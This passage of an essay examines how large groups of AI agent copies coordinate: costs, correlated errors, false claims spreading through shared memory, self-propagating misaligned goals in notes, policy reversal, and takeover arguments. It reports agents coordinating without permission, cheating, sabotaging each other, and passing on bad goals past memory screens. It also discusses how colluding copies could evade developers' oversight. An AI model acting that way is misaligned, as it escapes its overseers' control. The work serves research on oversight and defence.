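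The system in *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (2025) scaled almost linearly up to 500 agents, with coordination taking less than 10% of computing time. With more agents than that, reaching agreement took up most of the running time, and a person sometimes had to break a deadlock. The success rate fell from 95% with 10 agents to 84% with 1,000. Across these experiments, which measured different things, the useful size of a group ranged from four agents to 500. That size seems to depend so much on how agents communicate that α and β from one system would be a poor guide to another.

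### What large runs have cost

In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic estimated that such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. But a chat may involve no research, so the figure includes tokens used for the research itself as well as for coordination. Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with a single agent doing the same tasks, and found 285% more turns with an orchestrator.

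Cursor's SQLite experiment provides detailed bills for a much larger job. The Decoder lists these totals for the new swarm:

| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

All four runs eventually passed every test. According to Lin, workers used at least 69% of the tokens in each run, and more than 90% in most. Their share of the cost varied much more. It was 31% ($411) with Opus 4.8 as the planner and 89% ($9,373) in the GPT-5.5 run.

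The planners' share of the bill is therefore a poor measure of coordination costs. It was 69% of one bill and 11% of the other, largely because Composer 2.5 is so cheap. Planning includes design work that a single agent would also have had to do, and the workers' share includes tokens spent reading other agents' code and writing handoffs.

The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens at an average of 72 cents per million. That low price suggests that most of the tokens were cached text that agents were rereading.

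Spending less on planning didn't always save money. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so few tokens that its planning bill was slightly lower. The workers in its run then used several times as many tokens as those in the Opus run. There was only one run of each kind, so this could be chance, but a short plan may leave workers with more to find out for themselves.

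The Decoder also reports that 64 instances rewrote the programming tool Bun in 11 days for about $165,000, with an early version of Fable 5 doing most of the work. That is roughly $10 per instance per hour if they worked around the clock. In a group of 10,000 where every instance read every update, the updates alone would cost four times as much per instance.

### Disks, chips and the price of speed

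With hundreds of agents on one machine, Cursor also ran into hardware limits. After it limited each agent's memory use, the disk became the bottleneck. Compiling a program writes large intermediate files, and Lin reports that hundreds of agents compiling at once read and wrote many gigabytes per second. For example, 300 agents each writing 2 gigabytes per minute would together write 10 gigabytes per second. The agents spent much of their time waiting for compilation instead of writing code.

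A later run divided the browser's code into many self-contained packages, spent far less time on compilation and had several times the throughput. So a program's structure can limit how many agents work on it, even if they never edit the same file. Each agent has its own copy of the repository, but most files in these copies are identical, so Lin also suggests that the machine store each of these files once until an agent changes it.

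Chip memory also limits how many instances can run at once, because it has to hold every active instance's key-value cache. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) tested a model with 32 billion parameters on a server with eight chips, using contexts of 64,000 tokens. Total output rose with the number of sessions until the caches filled the memory at 128 sessions. It then levelled off at 5,130 tokens per second, or about 40 per session. At that rate, 10,000 sessions would need 79 servers. If updates from other agents doubled the length of every context, they would need about twice as many.

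Serving instances quickly also wastes some of the hardware's capacity. When the same server had to meet strict limits on response time, its output peaked at 2,050 tokens per second. Providers therefore charge less to customers who can wait. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that aren't urgent. OpenAI takes 30% off some background requests if it has two hours to complete them, and 40% off if it has eight.

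A group that has to keep in step can rarely use these discounts, because other agents may have changed the facts by the time an answer arrives. It may even be worth paying extra for speed when hundreds of workers are waiting for one planner. Fable 5.2's fast mode costs twice as much for up to 2.5 times the speed.

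## How shared context spreads errors and suppresses dissent

Shared updates can be wrong. Suppose an agent in the shop misreads an email and writes in the wiki that the finance department has stopped using its spreadsheet. Every copy that reads the entry may then rearrange the nightly report, whereas only one might have done so without a wiki. A reviewer that checks the change against the wiki will approve it. A poor common prompt misleads every copy from the start, as when hundreds of Cursor's agents followed a design that could not grow into a full browser.

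Copies of one model also tend to react to the same text in the same way. If one copy accepts the entry about the spreadsheet, the others probably will too, leaving no copy to object.

### What a majority vote can fix

A common remedy for mistakes is to ask several agents the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose each agent gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a vote of five fails only when at least three of them are wrong at once:

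10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

If all the agents get the same questions wrong, the vote fails 20% of the time, no matter how many agents vote. The table also shows an intermediate case in which half of each agent's mistakes come from questions that mislead every copy and the rest are independent.

| Agents voting | Independent mistakes | Half of mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
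|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% | 20% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 10.0% | 20% |

Voting removes the independent mistakes but not the shared ones, so in the middle case the error rate stays at or above 10% however many agents are added.

The same point can be put as an effective number of voters, with a formula of the kind that Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted to debating agents. If ρ is the average correlation between the agents' mistakes, n agents provide about as much evidence as

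n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. The formula follows from the variance of the share of agents that are right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives this variance as p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, where p is each agent's chance of being right. As n grows, the variance levels off at p(1 − p)ρ instead of shrinking to zero.

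### How often models make the same mistake

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured ρ for models that judge which of two responses is better. Ten judges, built from five small models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, so they provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their correlation was 0.56. Together they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, and no number of equally correlated judges would provide more than 1.8 judges' worth. Their majority was still right 93.3% of the time because each judge was accurate on its own, but their agreement added little to the evidence from any one of them.

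In that study, using leading models from different companies didn't help much, because their errors were about as correlated as those of three Google models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found a higher correlation between models from the same developer. Both studies found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested identical copies by asking Qwen3 models each question eight times. On difficult four-option science questions, two wrong answers to the same question matched 74% to 77% of the time when the model reasoned before answering, and 61% to 65% when it didn't. Wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Reasoning also made mistakes rarer, cutting the share of questions that a model got wrong more than half the time by an average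 factor of 2.7 across five question sets.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

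Making agents more varied helps more than adding more of them. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that two diverse agents could match or beat 16 identical ones, though the models were small and are now old. Giving agents different personas, with the mix of models unchanged, raised the accuracy of votes by 0.8 to 6.3 percentage points on two sets of questions. Different instructions may therefore make copies a little more independent, while a common prompt makes them less so.

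### Thirty agents and one branch name

Anthropic calls individual agents "low variance" because they often act alike where people would do many different things. In its game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name, `mvp-game-loop`. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

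A clash over a branch name wastes a minute or two, but the consequences were worse when Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. The tactic might have helped a single agent, but it failed because the others thought of it too.

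Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and run on different models. It suggests a central forum for agreeing on rules, but doubts that this would work with every model and prompt. Reading what other agents think can also reduce variety. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) studied groups in which each agent represented a different culture, and every group became less diverse after its agents saw one another's answers just once.

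### A lone voice that may be right or lying

When Anthropic had groups of four AI instances discuss two options and vote, only groups running Mythos 5 usually chose the better one. In this hidden-profile test, a group can choose well only if it listens to a member with facts that nobody else has. Anthropic compares the failures with research on people, whose discussions tend to converge on what everyone already knows. Members don't volunteer their own facts, or they stop pressing them once a consensus has formed. For example, Copy B might mention the spreadsheet once, then drop the subject when the other three keep discussing speed.

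A second test posed the opposite danger. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

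Anthropic points out that no single level of trust can fix both problems. Agents that trust each other more will listen to the lone member with the decisive fact, but also to a liar. Anthropic suggests counterparts to human institutions such as courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents mostly have no reputation to lose or colleagues who remember them.

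Agents could make use of a difference between the tests. The liar's reports contradict other reports, while a hidden-profile fact only lacks confirmation. An agent could discount a contradicted report and investigate an unconfirmed one, for instance by asking the finance department. The rule that Li and colleagues tested for shared memories required two independent sources in both cases, and so kept out most true claims.

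Pressure to agree can also affect values in ways that testing one instance at a time would miss. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that groups could remain stuck in a misaligned consensus even though every member gave acceptable answers when questioned alone.

### How far a false entry spreads

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents private memories and a shared, searchable collection of web pages. In the main tests, one agent promoted a false claim to five others that had no instruction to favour it. The researchers tested ten models on 540 invented claims. When asked directly, the models accepted 0% to 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds of searching, talking and writing, 34% to 96% of the other agents accepted them, depending on the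 model and on who could talk to whom. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 35% and GPT-5.5 averaged 50%.

The original web pages never mentioned the invented people and products, so the agents had little to check the claims against. Believing that a new product exists is understandable in those circumstances, but the four Qwen models also accepted 82% of the claims the researchers had classed as impossible.

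When the researchers silenced the promoter halfway through tests with two smaller models, acceptance of the claim changed by less than one percentage point over the remaining rounds. By then the claim was in the agents' memories and in the shared pages.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled this kind of spread. In each round, an agent that holds a false claim drops it with probability δ. An agent that doesn't hold it adopts it with probability β from each holder whose messages it reads. If every agent reads k others, a rare error grows when

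βk > δ

When the researchers fitted the model to groups with different structures, β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 and δ was never above 0.025, so agents almost never corrected a claim once they had adopted it. With δ at 0.025, a group whose members each read ten others could contain an error only if β were below 0.0025. A single false claim eventually reached 82% to 100% of the agents, and all of them when messages passed through a central hub. An orchestrator that misses an error can therefore pass it to everyone, even though Kim and colleagues found that orchestrators usually reduce the damage from splitting up work.

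### Corrections, sources and permissions

Yu and colleagues also compared defences. The first two in the table were in place from the start, and the last two began after the promoter had stopped.

| Defence | Honest agents accepting the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Label the original pages as official | 83.4% |
| Remind agents to think independently | 79.7% |
| Add articles refuting the claim | 57.1% |
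| Send a correction to every agent | 27.8% |

The official labels probably did little because the official pages didn't discuss the claims. The best defence relied on one message reaching every agent, which is also what makes shared context risky. Cursor's harness could send a correction the same way, since every new agent starts with the Field Guide's index in its context. But somebody has to discover the error first, and more than a quarter of the agents in the experiment still believed the claim after the correction.

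Other defences act before anyone knows that an entry is false. Xie and colleagues added a software layer that traces each claim to the earlier message it came from and intervenes when a doubtful claim starts to spread. It prevented the false claim from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

Tracking sources is harder when agents summarize. A suggestion from a web page can turn into "the user prefers this supplier" when an agent condenses it into a memory. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the platform record each memory's source separately, where the agent can't rewrite it. A claim then gets no more authority than its least trusted source. A memory from a web page can still inform an agent, but it can't authorize a purchase unless the user confirms it. In the paper's tests, this blocked every unauthorized high-risk action and let confirmed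 ones through. The method depends on the platform labelling sources and risks correctly. It also doesn't check whether a memory is true, so the shop's false note about the spreadsheet would pass if it came from a trusted agent.

The order of the checks matters too. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a store that limits who may read each entry, records its source and tracks which version is current. The store could reconstruct every entry's source, but it could also remove duplicates before looking for contradictions. A correction that closely resembles the original entry might then be removed as a duplicate.

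### Reviewers need different evidence

Asking another agent to check a claim helps less if both read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) showed agents true posts that suggested a rumour without establishing it. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five agents voted and when a judge reviewed the same posts along with the five agents' reports. A tool that checked whether any single post directly supported the rumour improved decision accuracy by 5.6 to 29 percentage points.

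This fits Lin's finding at Cursor that reviewers shown different evidence catch different errors. Lin compares the combined reviewers to a self-driving car that is safer than a human driver although none of its parts is perfect. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, three that miss the same errors will still miss 20% together, while three that err independently will miss only 0.8%. These percentages are illustrative, since Cursor gives no such figures. Lin considers the reviews worth the money because each one costs much less than the work it checks.

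Running reviewers on different models is another way to make them independent, but the extra models may be worse at the job. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. A majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly more often than a vote of the six leading models but less often than a vote of the best three.

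Mixing different models does not eliminate every shared mistake. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions. On one of these, all four gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram, because they followed the same convention. A group built from a single model can probably get a second opinion most easily by having a reviewer examine the original evidence before reading the group's notes.

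### Misbehaviour that starts in context

In incidents during 2026, agents coordinated without permission through channels they happened to share. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) notes that in one case, later agents accepted an earlier agent's mistaken interpretation of how their task was evaluated.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that such cases point to a neglected danger. Something in a model's context can lead it to start misbehaving even if it has no hidden bad goal, and other instances in a similar context are then likely to do the same. Much of the worry about AI is instead about a model that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere.

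Suppose each of 1,000 instances has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving each day. If the chances are independent, on average one instance misbehaves per day, and the other 999 can carry on and perhaps report it. If misbehavior depends entirely on something all the instances share, none misbehave on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 misbehave on the remaining day. The average is the same, but only the second group could do damage that requires a thousand agents.

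Anderson describes two ways this could happen. Ideas might pass from agent to agent, or many agents might encounter the same harmful text in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository. In either case, evidence that a model has no lasting hidden goal would not show that a group of its copies is safe. Anderson therefore recommends using a different model to monitor the agents, ideally one from another family.

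Anderson acknowledges that the evidence from the incidents is limited. Agents may have found the shared channel only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much they influenced each other. Anderson also considers correlated failures less dangerous than deliberate plotting by many agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) recorded unsafe practices passing between agents during a two-week live trial, but its case studies don't show how often this happens.

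Experiments suggest that it is currently easy to stop conspicuous ideas from spreading widely. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on, both in teams of six coding agents and along chains of agents that met in pairs. Harmful ideas generally spread less than harmless ones, and agents without a task were the most susceptible. In the chains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely, even when the researchers searched for ideas that could get past the warning. Warned agents often persuaded affected ones to delete the idea. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

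That warning worked far better than Yu and colleagues' reminder to think independently, probably because a message urging agents to copy it into their files looks odd, while a false fact looks like any other fact. Agents passed an idea on in 55% of attempts when it was in their automatically loaded file, compared with 17% when it was in another file. A store like the Field Guide, which the harness loads into every context, therefore needs stricter write permissions than an ordinary folder.

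In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) prompted an agent to hold a bad goal that it couldn't carry out itself, then tested whether a normal agent would later act on the notes it left. This happened in 71% of runs, and never when the first agent had no such prompt. Using a model to screen new memories reduced the rate to 34%. Removing the memory tool still left it at 11%, because agents wrote the goal in ordinary files instead. Across a wider set of runs, screening cut the rate from 48% to 14% for plainly harmful goals, but only from 68% to 40% for subtler ones, which could pass for ordinary policies or lessons. Checking the source of the notes doesn't help much either, because they come from an agent the system trusts.

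Some of these notes still worked after 100 sessions of unrelated tasks. Others stopped working. One failed because an agent doing an unrelated task had flagged it as malicious and written a warning in the same memory.

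## Could these means hold a very large organization together?

The largest single-project groups described so far had between a thousand and ten thousand instances. Some writers expect millions of copies of one mind to work together with much less friction than people do. The best-known arguments for this are older than any large group of language-model agents and were made with other kinds of AI in mind.

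### The case for unity

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any current system in many general fields. The members need not be brilliant. Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist as great as Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once.

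Bostrom thinks copies would have further advantages. Human groups waste effort because it is nearly impossible to give all their members the same purpose. A "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid this. A billion copies could also synchronize their databases every hour, so that each knew whatever any of them had just learned.

A language model, though, doesn't know a fact just because it is in a database. Current models have to read the entry or be trained on it. If a billion instances each recorded 500 tokens an hour, one hour's entries would fill 500,000 context windows of a million tokens each. Bostrom was writing about digital minds in general, and a future design might absorb memories without reading them.

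Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines a world run by ems, computer emulations of particular human brains. An employer trains one em and copies it many times, which spreads the cost of training over all the copies. Employers also copy whole teams that have worked well. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* adds that the members of such a team may come from several clans, each consisting of all the copies of one original person. In this world, ems trust their clans more than people trust their families, and their firms are larger and better managed than ours.

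Hanson expects conflicts of interest to persist because ems have human motives. He thinks clan nepotism would be a worse problem than family nepotism is today, and that shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities.

In the boldest scenario, from *What fully automated firms will look like* by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), Google replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Every copy would apply the same strategy, which would remove the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own interests instead of the owner's. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialized copies and reabsorb what they learned through summaries, shared internal states or changes to its weights. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication". He is describing future AIs that can do almost anything a person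 can, and he gives the whole picture a 25% chance of being roughly right.

These writers expect copying to reduce or remove conflicting interests, slow teaching and lossy communication. The evidence is strongest for teaching, because copying a model's weights copies its skills, and a harness can duplicate an instance together with its context. The evidence that copying prevents conflicting interests is weaker. Copies in Anthropic's turf war sabotaged each other over a single difference in their orders, so someone still has to give the copies a common aim.

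The claim about communication is the least certain. Experiments in sharing internal states have mostly used a few small models, and a full cache takes up as much of the receiver's context as the text would. Patel also mentions a reason to keep communicating in tokens: fitting a thought into a few of them forces the sender to work out what matters.

### Four arguments for limits

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asks why one big firm doesn't produce everything, given that managers can often arrange work more cheaply than a market can. He answers that each extra transaction may cost more to organize as the firm grows, and that managers make more mistakes about where to use their resources. A firm stops growing when one more transaction costs as much to organize inside the firm as on the market or in another firm. The costs of organizing rise when the work is spread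 out, varied or likely to be affected by changing prices. Inventions such as the telephone lower these costs and make firms larger.

Neither reason requires selfish employees. A manager with too much to keep track of will make mistakes even if everyone below is loyal. A third reason is that people may prefer to work for small firms, so a large one has to pay them more, but copies may have no such preference.

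Coase's theory therefore predicts larger firms if copies make internal communication cheaper, and Patel uses it to argue this. But Patel doesn't expect a single firm to take over the economy, because internal planning needs an outside measure of success, such as profit, to keep it from going astray. Copies could also make markets cheaper to use, for instance by negotiating contracts in seconds, which would favour smaller firms. Lin compares Cursor's tiers of planners to Coase's firms, but Coase's 1937 essay is mainly about where a firm ends and the market begins, so it gives little guidance on how to arrange a million copies inside one firm.

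Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a central board can't solve the problem of using facts known only to people on the spot by collecting them all and then issuing orders. The statistics it would work from lump together things that differ in place or quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. The shop's spreadsheet is one such detail. It matters a great deal to one report, but a summary of the company's software would probably leave it out.

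This argument is about information, so it applies to copies too. Hayek's remedy is to leave decisions to the person on the spot, and loyal copies make this easier because an owner can delegate to them without worrying that they will enrich themselves. But a copy on the spot still has to learn what is happening elsewhere. In Hayek's economy, prices convey much of this, and software can imitate them. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes groups of agents that coordinate by market-like rules and gradually specialize, on tasks from mathematics to hardware design. An agent can learn from a price that database time is scarce, but not that the finance department reads the report at six.

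Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, somebody has to divide the tasks again, and more pairs of people may need to talk.

None of this depends on self-interest, but copies avoid part of it. A new instance already knows how to program, and if the harness duplicates an experienced instance, the copy also starts with that instance's knowledge of the project. But the work still has to be divided again, and the number of pairs grows as before.

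Brooks also thought that a good system needs conceptual integrity, meaning that its design should seem to come from one mind. Cursor's old swarm suggests that using copies of one model doesn't guarantee this. Its planners ran on the same model but were unaware of each other, and they built three separate packages for SQL.

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains management as a way to economize on expertise. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who pass the hardest ones further up. In a simple version of the model, each worker meets one problem an hour, can't solve a share u of them, and takes up h hours of a manager's time with each question. One manager can then support

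n = 1/(h × u)

workers. If workers can't solve 10% of their problems and each question takes six minutes, n is 100. If better training cuts the unsolved share to 1%, n is 1,000.

Garicano's argument doesn't need self-interest either. It assumes that knowledge is hard to acquire, which is true of only some knowledge when the workers are copies. Training is expensive, but it is done once and gives every copy the same expertise, so a worker gains nothing by asking a manager with identical weights how to solve an equation. The worker may still have to ask which of two database designs another team has chosen, and smarter models will not necessarily ask fewer questions like that.

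The original theory fits well when the models differ. Cursor's strong planners and cheaper workers resemble a firm's experts and ordinary staff, and Lin argues that a large project needs the strongest model at only a few moments.

### The largest runs so far

No published run comes close to a million instances working on one project.

| Run | Agents at once | Task | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
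| Anthropic's games, August 2026 | 10 to 80 | Fantasy game | Mostly by playing it |
| Anthropic's second Fermat proof, November 2026 | 1,000 | Mathematical proof | Proof-checking software |
| Cursor's browser, early 2026 | About 2,000 at the peak | Web browser | Partly by compiling and testing |
| OpenAI's mathematics run, 2026 | 10,000 | One mathematics problem | By checking the argument |

The browser figure comes from Willison's interview. Lin writes that most of Cursor's runs peaked at several hundred agents, so 2,000 was exceptional. A million agents would be 500 times Cursor's 2,000 and 100 times the number OpenAI used.

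The number of agents is also a poor measure of how much they relied on each other. Lin reports that in Cursor's old SQLite run, 1,173 different agents changed the same file in under two hours. They had a lot of contact, but it also produced thousands of merge conflicts. Ten thousand agents that try separate approaches to a problem may need less coordination than ten that work on a shared design.

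Bostrom thought collective intelligence worked best on problems that divide into parts that members can solve in parallel and verify independently. He doubted that an office building full of hack writers could produce a novel as good as *In Search of Lost Time*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's discussion of his chapter, adds that a collective usually has more communication overhead than a single faster mind.

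One participant in that discussion also questions whether MegaEarth's geniuses would achieve much. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, which he blames on a scientific community that can't absorb what it produces. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Either explanation would mean diminishing returns for a million copies, but better coordination could fix only the first problem.

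Large groups have done best where the work divides well and its correctness can be checked without relying on an agent's opinion. Proofs and much of the search for security flaws meet both conditions. The browser was harder to divide, but the compiler still gave every agent the same feedback. In one later run, a major restructuring left the code badly broken, and Lin reports that the agents got it close to working again within a few days. People supplied the taste, judgement and direction.

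Anthropic blamed its bad games largely on the models' taste, which better coordination would not have improved. A thousand copies that agree on what makes a good game will still build a bad one if they are all wrong. This kind of work needs judgement that is good as well as shared, and the largest runs provide almost no evidence that adding copies supplies it.

### Reversing one policy for a million instances

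Suppose the shop has grown into a company run by a million instances. Their common prompt allows them to refund a customer up to $100 without asking anyone. At noon, after a wave of fraudulent claims, the owner decides that a person must approve every refund.

If N instances each issue r refunds an hour, and the news takes an average of d hours to reach them, the number they issue under the old policy is about

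N × r × d

The table assumes two refunds an hour from each instance and compares three ways of sending the news.

| How the news arrives | Average delay | Refunds under the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| The harness adds it to every context before the next step | 1 minute | 33,000 |
| Orchestrators pass it down three levels, at 5 minutes each | 15 minutes | 500,000 |
| Instances read it only when they start | 1 hour | 2 million |

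The harness is the fastest of the three, but it can't interrupt a step that has already begun. If an instance started a script at 11:59 to work through 5,000 claims, it won't read the message until the script finishes, and the script will keep paying claims until then.

In a hierarchy, an orchestrator that fails to pass on a change can leave every worker below it uninformed. If each orchestrator has 100 subordinates, one omission just below the top affects 10,000 workers. If each orchestrator in the two lower tiers has a 1% chance of leaving out the change, about 20,000 workers on average won't hear of it.

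The slowest method works like Cursor's Field Guide, whose index reaches agents only when they start. If instances end at random, after another hour on average, about 368,000 of the original million will still be running at one o'clock, 50,000 at three and 2,500 at six. An instance paused at 11:50 and resumed next week may also still have the old policy in its context.

Instances can receive the message and still misapply it. The old policy remains in their earlier context, and perhaps in shared notes and handoffs. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, more than a quarter of agents still accepted a false claim after a correction had gone to all of them. An order from the owner should carry more weight than a correction from another agent, but if only 1% of the million instances misapply it, they will issue 20,000 unapproved refunds an hour.

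Wording can also cause trouble. Lin found GPT-5.6 Sol unusually sensitive to literal and emphasized wording, and Cursor dropped the model from the SQLite comparison after its runs spiralled out of control. A message in capital letters forbidding refunds might lead a group of such instances to refuse even refunds that a person had approved. The new policy also doesn't cover refunds that instances promised at 11:55 and haven't yet paid. Copies may well handle these the same way. Customers would then get consistent treatment, but a wrong guess would affect all of them.

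The company can avoid most of this by changing the payment system to reject any refund without an approval code. This ends the old policy immediately, even if most instances haven't received the new one. Any instance that tries to issue a refund without a code gets an error message that explains the new rule, much as Cursor's agents learn of a change to core code when their own code stops compiling.

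This works because software can recognize an unapproved refund. It would have more difficulty with a policy such as "be more sympathetic to long-standing customers", so the company has to rely on a million instances to understand that policy and apply it sensibly.

The two kinds of policy also differ in how the company can confirm compliance. Software can count a million acknowledgements, but each one shows only that a message arrived. If one is missing, the instance may have crashed, be busy or never have received the message. For refunds, the company can compare every payment with the list of approvals. For sympathy, it has to read a sample of conversations. If it checks n randomly chosen instances and finds none still following the old policy, it can be about 95% confident that the true share is below

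3/n

With 3,000 clean checks, up to 1,000 of the million workers could still be following the old policy. To bring that down to 100, the company needs 30,000 clean checks. These figures hold only if the reviewer never misses a violation, but a reviewer running on the same model as the workers may misunderstand the policy in the same way.

Even the slow version of this reversal would be very quick for a human organization of a million people, which might need weeks of memos and training. Copies that receive orders through a common harness have an advantage, and it is greatest for rules that the surrounding software can enforce. The copies' similarity matters least for those rules.

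### Whether coordination could bring decisive power

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow complete domination of the world. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman gives one argument that copies could gain such a lead. He expects competition to favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim.

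Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* quotes Shulman's main example, a first strike that would destroy the enemy completely but lead to retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's own population. Individuals who care about their own survival would see this as a disaster. A superorganism could treat it like the ordinary deletion and replacement of copies. To keep its members loyal, it could let each one work only briefly before replacing it with a fresh copy of the same saved state.

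Hanson replies that copies with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. Copies that have adapted to different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind with all their skills, and an organization that keeps going back to one saved state loses much of its innovation. He also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains Shulman describes. Hanson expects organizations of copies to be somewhat larger than today's, but sees no reason for them to grow to the size of a civilization.

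Language-model instances already work roughly as Shulman proposes, since each new one starts from the same weights. This limits drift in what they learned in training, but not in what they pick up from context. Hanson's objection about lost learning also applies, but less strongly, because an instance can leave notes for its successors.

Experiments with agents can support either side. On the more worrying reading, copies only have to coordinate better than their opponents. Human organizations have gained great power despite rivalry, confusion and slow communication. Some dangerous work also divides well. Agents looking for a way into a computer network can fail thousands of times if one of them succeeds, and they can test whether code works by running it. Groups of agents are also improving quickly. Anthropic reported its bad games and its 1,000-agent proof only three months apart. The tasks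 were very different, so this doesn't measure progress in coordination, but it is a reason not to rely on today's failures for safety.

On the more reassuring reading, taking and holding power is more like the game than the proof. It requires decisions about what opponents will do, whom to trust and when to act, which no checker can confirm in advance. Opponents may also have a million copies of their own. If an organization's copies all misjudge a situation the same way, the whole plan can fail at once. Anthropic concludes from its experiments that coordination doesn't naturally follow from greater intelligence or the alignment of individual agents. But its newest models were much better at some parts of coordination, such as reaching a truce and using facts that only one member knew.

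Permission to coordinate also makes a large difference. Developers built the databases, repositories and harnesses that the successful groups used, and could inspect them. Copies acting against their developers would have to use those channels unnoticed or find others, and any instance that reported the plan could expose it. Copies working for a government or a company's owner would have neither problem. The evidence on large groups is therefore more relevant to what people could do with a million obedient copies than to what the copies could do by themselves.

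For both, the case for decisive power is strongest where a plan consists of many separate attempts whose results software can check. It is weaker for a long campaign that depends on secrecy, local knowledge and good judgement, because no one has shown that a very large group of copies can handle even a peaceful project of that kind.
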